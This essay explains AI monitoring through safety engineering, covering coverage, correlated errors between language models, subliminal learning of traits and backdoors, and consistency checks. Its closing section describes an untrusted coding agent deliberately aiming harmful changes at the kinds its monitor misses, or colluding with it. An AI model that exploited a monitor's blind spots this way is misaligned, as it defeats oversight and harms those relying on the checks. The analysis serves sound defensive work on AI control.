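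A monitor's false alarm can be dangerous, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate the monitor's designers had considered implausible. The monitor therefore treated the correct readings as a sign that a data connection had failed. This triggered a reset that blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to regain control.

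The opposite happened on an Airbus A340 in 2005, when two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, would have preferred to monitor how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier and would seldom cause a false alarm.

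The monitor on Flight 903 worked as designed, but its rule was a poor test of whether the connection had failed. Littlewood and Rushby therefore warn that the value of even a perfect monitor is limited by the property it checks.

### A language model that has already missed something

Suppose that the company's monitor is a language model, and that someone has seen it approve a harmful change. The monitor is then certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1, and the bound is:

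1/1,000 × 1 = 1/1,000

This is the same as for the agent with no monitor. The monitor may still catch 99 of every 100 harmful changes, and the company should keep using it, but the company can't claim credit for the monitor under this argument.

According to Littlewood and Rushby, once the final tests reveal a failure, developers can no longer claim that the channel is perfect and have to replace it entirely. A company could retrain its monitor to catch the change it missed, but would then have to justify from the beginning the claim that the new monitor is perfect. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a large language model would never approve a harmful change, even if nobody had yet found one that it had approved.

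Treating the monitor as quasi-perfect does not help, because the bound for a quasi-perfect channel is a weighted average of ε and p_A and so can't be lower than the smaller of the two. If the company sets ε at 1 in 100 to match the monitor's miss rate, the bound is at least 1 in 1,000, which is the agent's failure rate without a monitor.

### Making the untrusted component supply the evidence

Leaving machine learning out of a monitor is one way to keep it simple. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a learned component in a sensor but not in the guards that check for danger. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, and machine learning might make their behaviour impossible to verify.

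A simple monitor may not be able to tell what is safe. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues want a self-driving car's monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), honest (intervening only when necessary) and sound (preventing accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor can't be all three. For example, in snow, lidar picks up reflections from the flakes. If the monitor brakes for a few nearby reflections, it will brake for snow, but if it waits for many, the car may hit a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow would solve this, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

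Their solution is to have the untrusted controller do the filtering and then prove to the monitor that the road is clear:

1. The lidar unit signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but can't alter them or make them up.
2. The controller removes the reflections that it attributes to snow. From the rest, it selects a set of points and sends them to the monitor with the action it proposes.
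3. The monitor checks that the points are farther away than the car's stopping distance, and that they cover the lane ahead without large gaps. If they don't, it blocks the action.

This works because each reflection is evidence that nothing blocks the path between the lidar unit and the point that reflected the light. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow, it leaves out the points on the branch, and the monitor rejects the evidence because of the gap. So the monitor does not depend on how the controller recognises snow, and a filtering error can't make it accept a blocked road as clear.

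Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti but stopped it when the controller wrongly filtered out the cables. The monitor had 82 lines of code, while the controller had 2,231 even though it used no machine learning. A real controller would be far larger.

The monitor can't make finer distinctions than the evidence allows. For example, it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. At one setting of the permitted gap, it could rule out an obstacle 90 cm wide at 96 metres, which is enough to detect a car but not a motorcycle.

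Lane markings were harder to check than obstacles because a lane is a social convention that the monitor has to recognise in an image. The monitor rejected correct lanes when the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. Another version checked whether the supposed lines lay on the ground, but it had to rely on the controller's own estimate of where the ground was, so engineers would have to assure that estimate too.

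The company could similarly require every change from its coding agent to come with a computer-checkable proof that the change will never show one customer's records to another. A small program can check each step of a proof, even if the proof was very hard to find. But someone first has to state the property precisely, and nobody can do that for a requirement as broad as "no security holes".

In Certified Control, engineers decide in advance what counts as enough evidence. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) suggests that leaving this decision to the model may be risky. The researchers had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including playing video games and managing computing capacity. The agents also wrote checks to detect when the programs' assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment so that the programs failed but the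 tasks could still be done.

The programs had performed well before the change, but the checks that OpenAI's Codex wrote missed between 52% and 89% of the failures in four of the five domains. A much simpler rule raised an alarm whenever a program's number of successes fell below half its usual level, and it missed only 7% to 9% of the failures in three of those four domains. A program that compiled reports could not use this rule because it could not check whether a report was correct.

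Codex wrote much better checks when it knew that only those checks would call it back to repair the program. Its miss rate fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to zero in the reporting task. So Codex could write good checks, but a program's high score didn't show whether it had.

### A safer driver and a less effective monitor

Most monitors for capable models will not be even nearly perfect. Popov and Strigini explain that the coverage of such a monitor depends on the component it checks, because the monitor judges each task together with the component's answer. A different component therefore gives it different cases to judge, even if the tasks stay the same.

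One example is a program that calculates the sine of a number between 0 and 2. A simple checker raises an alarm if the answer is greater than 1, or clearly greater than the number itself. It catches every error from a faulty program that always answers 2, but none from one that always gives half the correct value, so its coverage depends on the program it checks. A checker can avoid this dependence if it is designed to catch every possible error, for example by reversing the calculation and comparing the result with the original number.

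Terrosi and colleagues looked for the effect in a simulated car. They trained a neural network to drive the car using reinforcement learning and saved five versions of it at successive points in training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It used lidar and a conventional program to detect obstacles and brake.

They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each scenario first ran without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed every crash exactly and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. Coverage was the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented.

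Training made the driver much safer by itself. Between the first and fifth versions, crashes in default traffic fell from 95 to 29 per 100 km. But the later comparison between the second and fifth versions, the two safest drivers, was less encouraging:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per 100 km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per 100 km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Second | 50 | 0.76 | 12.0 |
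| Default | Fifth | 29 | 0.57 | 12.5 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 69 | 0.75 | 17.3 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 51 | 0.60 | 20.4 |

In default traffic, the fifth version of the driver caused 21 fewer crashes per 100 km than the second, but the monitor also prevented about 21 fewer. So the driver had improved almost entirely in situations that the monitor could already handle. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did.

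If an engineer had measured the monitor's coverage with the second version and assumed it would stay the same, they would have expected about 11 crashes per 100 km from the fifth version, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 17, so the estimate would have been 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen and do not claim to know how common it is. Their car was at an early stage of training and crashed far more often than any real car could be allowed to. They followed only one course of training. In their replay method, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas a real car that brakes without good reason may be hit from behind.

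Each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57. The small rise from 12.0 to 12.5 crashes could easily be chance, so the claim that a better driver made the monitored car more dangerous is less well established. Every version of the driver was still safer with the monitor than without it.

### Does the same happen with AI monitors?

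Newer experiments have found similar falls in coverage when the monitor is an AI model. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated robot arm that had to put a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, judged from a picture whether the robot had succeeded. In one common failure, called a "hover", the robot kept holding the cube above the tray floor.

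The robot learned from attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successful, and the training did not use the judge's verdicts. The robot's success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Over the same period, the share of hovers that the judge wrongly accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%, although the judge had not changed. The robot had no incentive to fool the judge, so coverage can fall without such an incentive.

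This is probably because the camera was low and in front of the tray, so the rim could hide the gap beneath a cube that the robot was holding just above the floor. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. About 31% of the untrained robot's hovers were below the rim, compared with about 52% of the trained robot's.

In this experiment, the pair still became much safer. Undetected hovers fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts because the robot hovered much less often. But assuming constant coverage would again have been too optimistic. The trained robot hovered 175 times in 10,000 attempts, and the judge accepted 86 of these hovers, compared with about 55 expected at the old miss rate.

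Someone who knew that the rim mattered could have made a much better prediction. With the untrained robot, the judge accepted 86% of the hovers below the rim and 6% of those above it. Applying these two rates to the trained robot's hovers gives about 84 accepted, close to the actual 86. But this calculation requires knowing which kinds of failure to count separately and how often the new robot produces each. An earlier set of test images included hovers only above the rim, and the judge accepted none of that set's failures from this camera position.

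Guan and colleagues established the main result for only one judge, one task and one camera position. The robot followed a script with a few adjustable settings. When they refitted those settings to all the attempts, including the failures, the judge's miss rate still rose by just over half as much. Part of the effect may therefore come from how they adjusted the robot, and a robot controlled by a neural network might behave differently.

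Broader evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 14 open language models and GPT-4o both to solve problems and to check solutions, on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. The checkers caught a substantially smaller share of wrong answers when these came from stronger models, while the difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect on this share.

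A weaker model can gain more from a checker than a stronger one. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the difference in accuracy between a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma 2 shrank by about three-quarters.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in advanced mathematics with more capable models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. As a checker, Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors. A company would have the same arrangement if it used a weaker trusted monitor to check a stronger untrusted model.

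Both studies compare different models rather than successive versions of one, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is not the same as a harmful action. Still, the results suggest that a company that moves to a more capable agent should expect its monitor's coverage to fall, unless it has evidence to the contrary.

### Replacing the model and keeping the monitor

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the model and monitor together every time the model changes. They acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing each component separately.

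Even if a monitor only looks for unusual inputs, and so could be tested without the model, developers need to test whether it predicts the errors of the model they deploy. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land using cameras, notes that unusual inputs are only a rough guide to a model's errors. A model may handle some unusual inputs correctly and fail on ordinary ones.

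*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measures that apply to the model and monitor together. "Safety gain" is how much safer the model is with the monitor than without it, and "residual hazard" is the danger that remains compared with an ideal model. A third measure covers what is lost through unnecessary interventions. In Terrosi's default traffic, the monitor's safety gain would be 38 crashes prevented per 100 km with the second version of the driver, and only about 17 with the fifth. The residual hazard hardly changed between the two, so the large drop in safety gain doesn't mean that the combined system became much more dangerous. A company with a limit on harm has to watch the residual hazard.

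How much work a new agent creates for the company depends on the monitor. If the monitor is a short program that may be perfect at preventing deletions, the company can keep its estimate of P_B, provided the estimate covers every command any agent might give, including those the old agent never used. The company then has to check that the new agent introduces no new common cause of failure, and to estimate the new agent's failure rate, which takes about 3,000 consecutive changes without a harmful one.

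If the monitor is a language model that looks for security holes, the company has to test the new pair directly, on about 300,000 changes. At 100 changes an hour, this takes about four months, and by then the developer may well have released another version of the agent.

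## How far does shared training make language models err together?

Testing the agent and its monitor directly takes so long that the company might instead choose a monitor that is unlikely to make the agent's mistakes. Engineers who want two programs to fail differently hire separate teams to write them. The equivalent for language models is to get the monitor from another developer, but models from different developers still have a lot in common. The table lists five things that two models can share, and how much evidence there is that each makes them err together.

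| What the models share | How it comes about | Evidence that it makes them err together |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Most developers use large parts of the public internet | Small effect in experiments on small models, presumed for large ones |
| Base model | Both start as copies of one pretrained model and then receive different further training | Large effect in experiments on small models |
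| Teacher | Developers train both to imitate the same model, which they call distillation | Experiments show that traits pass from teacher to student, but an effect on shared mistakes is only presumed |
| Preference training | Developers reward the kinds of answer that people rate highly | Presumed |
| Developer | One company builds both, so they may share any of the above | Statistical association, usually modest |

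### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a public comparison of models by Stanford University, each question had three wrong answers, so random picks would match a third of the time. Among its 71 models, the average pair matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

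They then used regression to estimate how much shared features add to this agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. A company that buys both its agent and its monitor from the top of the leaderboard may therefore get more agreement on errors than one that buys two mediocre models from the same developer.

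This measure covers only the cases where both models are wrong, and leaves out how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes account of both:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each samples its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two and with errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or a little under 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement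 than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with a role for preference training but does not isolate it. A different architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive. Goel and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary.

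Faulty answer keys may partly explain why the errors of more accurate models overlapped more in both studies. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer, and both will be marked as making the same mistake. As a model's real errors become rarer, such questions make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

Goel and colleagues also tested models in a role closer to a monitor's. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, and accuracy explained only part of this. For example, a large Qwen model approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a large Llama model, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions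 (51% correct, against 41% for the small Qwen model). This suggests that a monitor is more likely to approve work from an agent that resembles it, though Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation.

Language models also tend to err together when they forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The three models come from different developers, but their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The correlations stayed about the same when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

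These figures overstate how alike the models are, because every forecaster's error is calculated from the same outcome. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also tended to overestimate how likely events were to happen, which is a clearer sign of a shared bias. Spiro suggests that the models err together because of overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architectures, but the study could not separate these causes.

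### A common base model or a common teacher

To isolate a cause, researchers have to train models that differ in one respect at a time, which is affordable only for small models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) found that safety failures correlated at 0.98 between small models with a common base model, at 0.81 when the base models came from separate training runs on the same data, and at 0.78 when the data also differed. So a monitor that starts as a copy of the agent's base model is a particularly poor choice. But 0.78 is still a high correlation, and those models also had the same safety training.

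A different line of research looks at what one model can pass on to another through training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect in 2025 that they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
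2. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when the teacher and student had the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar push as it imitates the numbers. Adding that push directly to an untrained model largely reproduced the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers have also transmitted capabilities and backdoors this way. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

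Models without a common origin can also pass on traits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on numbers generated by teacher models and compared them with control students. When the teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of the students in one model family came to prefer the teacher's favorite animal more than any control did. The probability that these students named that animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the base models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of the students exceeded every control, with a typical increase of less than one percentage point.

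Tang and colleagues also tested another form of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives each possible next word. Developers commonly train small models on a larger model's probabilities. In these tests, a common base model did not consistently give an advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, the effect fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left the probabilities of animal names out of the training signal.

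Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In one of their tests, 50% of a student model's answers named wolves when the model had the same standing instructions as in training, but only 13% did without them, compared with 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of a small set of added parameters (LoRA). Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training a whole model, though a small one.

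These experiments show that a developer can't rule out inherited traits by reading the training data and removing everything suspicious. Most of them concern favourite animals, so they don't show that a teacher and its student miss the same security holes. Still, a monitor trained on the agent's outputs, or on those of a model that also taught the agent, may share a cause of error with the agent that inspecting the data might not reveal. If the two share a disposition to cause harm, collusion could also become easier.

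### How many votes does a panel have?

If one monitor is likely to share the agent's blind spots, the company might add more monitors and let them vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

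Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

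The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best member clearly beat the panel. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). If they had erred independently, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

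Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel was worth 1.9 independent votes.

The task may exaggerate the problem, because annotators often disagreed about the items and some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. In a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth about 2.

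Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and any two of them fail together on exactly one question. All three might fail on the same question, and each might then fail alone on one other question. Or each pair might fail together on a different question, so that at least one model is right on every question. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

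Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often models all fail on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models from the first half of 2026. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that accounted for pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. Chen found the same pattern in programming tasks graded by running the code. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few wrong answer keys would inflate it. Still, a company that adds a second and third monitor can't use how often each pair misses the same harmful change to work out how often all three will.

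### False agreement and the consistency floor

A monitor can approve or block an action without producing an answer of its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closer to this task by asking models whether a claim is true. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets: simple factual statements, questions that invite common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and film reviews.

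Gorbett and colleagues define a false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. The equivalent here is the agent treating a harmful change as safe and the monitor approving it. The rate of false agreement follows the joint failure formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims. But using the formula requires knowing which claims are false, and a company rarely knows which of its agent's everyday changes are harmful.

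They therefore devised a lower limit on false agreement, the consistency floor, that requires no answer key. The method pairs each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example:

- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

Each model judges the two claims separately. If a model accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without doing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever it is. The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims.

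Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, for example accepting that 61 is larger than 72 and rejecting that it is smaller. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip. A model that flips a pair is wrong but consistent, so without an answer key its verdict looks the same as a correct one.

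They prove that no method can raise the floor without an answer key or further assumptions. If two models both flip a pair, swapping the labels "true" and "false" on the two claims would make the same verdicts correct. The verdicts alone therefore can't show whether the models are both right or both wrong.

In the experiments, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%. With the same correction, they looked at cases where both models accepted the same claim from a pair. On three of the datasets, that claim was false in 8% to 37% of these cases for a typical pair of models, but only 2% to 11% could be certified from the floor. On simple factual statements,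 the accepted claim was false less than 3% of the time.

To use this method on live changes, the company could ask both models whether a change opens a security hole and, separately, whether the change leaves the software as secure as before. If both models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, they would share an error that the company could count without expert review. A high floor is a good reason to reject a pair of models. But a monitor trained to give consistent answers would rarely contradict itself, so its floor would be close to zero however many security holes it missed, and a low floor is therefore not a reason to trust the pair.

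### A different family or a look inside

Gorbett and colleagues also tested two popular suggestions for making a monitor's errors more independent. One is to choose a model from a different family. The other is to read the monitor's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of its answer. To read the activations, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether a claim is true.

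Errors correlated more strongly between models of the same family than between models of different families, at 0.36 versus 0.26 with one type of probe and 0.42 versus 0.35 with another. False agreement was higher within families than across them with the first type (9.8% versus 8.9%), but slightly lower with the second (8.4% versus 8.9%).

This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. The table leaves them out and splits false agreement on the first type of probe into the two terms of the joint failure formula.

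| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| False agreement expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| False agreement added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Choosing a model from a different family reduced only the part that comes from correlation, by about one percentage point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they shared a family. Chen's newer models also showed only a small family effect. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of subjects, and at 0.40 within and 0.38 across on a harder test.

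These models made many errors, so independent errors alone would have produced about half of all false agreements. Family can matter more when failures are rare, as in the coding example, because almost all joint failures then come from correlation. Reducing a correlation of 0.25 by the same proportion as the drop from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the harmful changes that get through from about 800 to about 580 per million opportunities. That would be a worthwhile improvement for the company, but the rate would still be 58 times its limit.

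Reading activations reduced false agreement more than changing model family did. When Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with answers that accepted the same share of claims, false agreement was 9.1% for the probes and 13.3% for the answers. The probes' errors were no less correlated than the answers' (0.28 compared with 0.25), so the improvement came from their greater accuracy, which lowered the false agreement expected from independent errors from 9.3% to 5.4%. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples while the models answered without such training. The probes' remaining errors were harder to find, because probes trained on both claims of a pair tend to flip them consistently.

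Disagreement between two probes judging the same claims exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that both probes had accepted. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 64% of the time on new kinds. A detector that read both models' activations did no better than one that read only the better model's. A good probe trained just to recognise true claims did better than the detector, at 90%. This suggests the company would do better to look for a more accurate monitor than for a special method of detecting shared errors.

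### Do these results apply to missed harmful actions?

Nearly all of these studies measure unintentional mistakes on questions with known answers. A monitor has to notice that an action is harmful, which is a different skill, and the agent may cause harm without making a mistake. Kohli warns that correlations may be different in code review. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they think errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing. In that setting, the monitor reads the agent's own account of its work, and an error in the agent's reasoning may persuade the monitor if the two reason similarly.

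The question format also matters, because multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance. When 67 models take such a test, at least one is likely to guess the right answer to a question even if none of them knows it. Chen put the same graduate-level science questions to models without answer options, which code changes also lack, and found that all of the models failed on 12.7% of the questions.

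The correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured can't be applied directly to the coding agent. They found a correlation of 0.36 within model families, but the highest possible correlation between the agent's and the monitor's failures is 0.315. They also report how much of the greatest possible overlap the errors reached, which was 36% with one type of probe and 48% with the other. If the same shares applied to the coding agent, the monitor would miss between 37% and 49% of the agent's harmful changes, instead of the 1% a company would expect if it assumed zero correlation. These figures aren't predictions, because nobody knows whether the shares stay the same when failures become rare.

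Many of the most worrying results concern pairs of strong models, but a trusted monitor is usually weaker than the model it watches. It might therefore share fewer of that model's mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, a pair with one model a standard deviation above average accuracy and the other a standard deviation below would agree on errors about 16 points less often than a pair with both above average.

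However, a low correlation between two models' errors may only mean that the weaker model makes many additional mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one student's program failed on every input where a shared fault made a better program fail, and on many others. The correlation between their failures was only moderate, even though the worse program provided no protection.

Goel and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a weaker model can add. They took small models already trained on a task and used their answers to train larger models. The larger models improved more on tasks where the small and large models had initially made different mistakes, so the small models had information that the larger ones lacked. But the estimates imply that the small models were right on only about a fifth of the questions that a larger model still got wrong after training on the correct answers,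 so as monitors they would have exposed about a fifth of its errors.

A weak monitor may also reject good work. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, scoring other models' answers against the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted the mistakes they shared. They also underrated more accurate models, since a judge that got a question wrong would mark the correct answer as wrong. If a monitor compares each change with what it would have done, it will block many sound changes from a stronger agent. The company would then be tempted to make the monitor more lenient, which would let more harmful changes through.

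## What if the model fails on purpose, or the two components collude?

The failures discussed so far were accidents, and those that were correlated were correlated only because the same cases were hard for both components. Integrity levels also assume that a fault is no more likely to occur when the safeguard would miss it. A fire doesn't break out because the pump is broken, and engineers who develop a pump controller rigorously expect that whatever triggers its remaining faults won't depend on whether anything else will catch them.

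An untrusted model may fail on purpose, which here means that its harmful actions depend on what the monitor is likely to miss. This can happen without anything like a human plan. If developers reward a model whenever the monitor approves its work, training pushes the model towards whatever the monitor approves, including harmful changes that the monitor misses.

### Why safety standards leave malice to security standards

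IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to other standards for countermeasures, including the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. ISO 26262 requires carmakers to keep their functional safety and cybersecurity teams in contact. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity work itself.

The security standard IEC 62443 also has four levels, but each describes an attacker instead of a failure rate. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 2 against deliberate violations by people with simple means, few resources and little motivation. Level 4 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation. ISO/SAE 21434, another security standard, includes a method that rates how feasible an attack is by the time, expertise,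 knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment it requires.

By these criteria, the coding agent would be a formidable attacker because it is an expert programmer, has read the company's code, and has legitimate access all day. But the company cannot convert any security level into a probability and multiply it by 1/1,000.

The agent also doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security. For Bloomfield and Rushby, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. They want AI developers to consider both internal faults, such as hallucinations, and external threats, such as rogue users. An agent that works against its monitor is inside the system but behaves like an outside attacker. The company can deal with this by drawing the system boundary around the monitor alone and treating the agent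 as part of the monitor's environment.

### From the average miss to the chosen miss

A monitor's miss rate is an average over different kinds of harmful change. If the agent makes harmful changes at rate p, q(x) is the share of them that are of kind x, and m(x) is the monitor's miss rate for that kind, then:

P(harmful change gets through) = p × Σₓ q(x) m(x)

The company's test uses its own mix of harmful changes in place of q(x). An agent that errs by accident may have a different mix, but has no particular tendency towards the kinds that the monitor misses. An agent that fails on purpose tends towards those kinds, and at worst all its harmful changes are of the kind that the monitor misses most often, which raises the sum to the largest m(x).

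Suppose the monitor always misses one kind of harmful change and catches every other kind. If that kind makes up 1% of the harmful changes in the company's test, the monitor's measured miss rate is 1 in 100, as in the original example. The agent still makes 1,000 harmful changes per million opportunities.

| Share of the agent's harmful changes that are of the missed kind | Harmful changes that get through, per million opportunities |
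|---|---|
| 1% (as in the test) | 10 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

In the last row, the monitor is useless, although it would still catch 99 of 100 harmful changes if the company repeated its test.

Random testing gives little protection against this. If the kind of change that the monitor misses made up only 1 in 1,000 of the harmful changes the company samples from, a test with 300 changes would have a 74% chance of including none of that kind. The company would then correctly conclude that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 harmful changes on average. An agent that errs by accident would rarely make a change of the missed kind, but an agent that deliberately made only such changes could get all of them past the monitor.

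The agent's failure rate also becomes less informative. An agent that causes harm only when it is unlikely to be caught will have a better record than one that fails by accident, so a low failure rate no longer shows that the agent is safe.

The last row is a worst case, because it assumes the agent knows exactly what the monitor misses. If the agent guesses wrong, the monitor catches it, and the company may respond much more severely to an apparently deliberate attempt than to an honest mistake, perhaps by withdrawing the model. Keeping details of the monitor secret therefore helps, but it doesn't restore the original calculation, since an agent could guess the monitor's weaknesses from those that such monitors usually have.

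### What intent does to a possibly perfect monitor

An agent can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, so a monitor that may be perfect seems like a better defence. But deliberate failure weakens the bound p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that the agent fails and p_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

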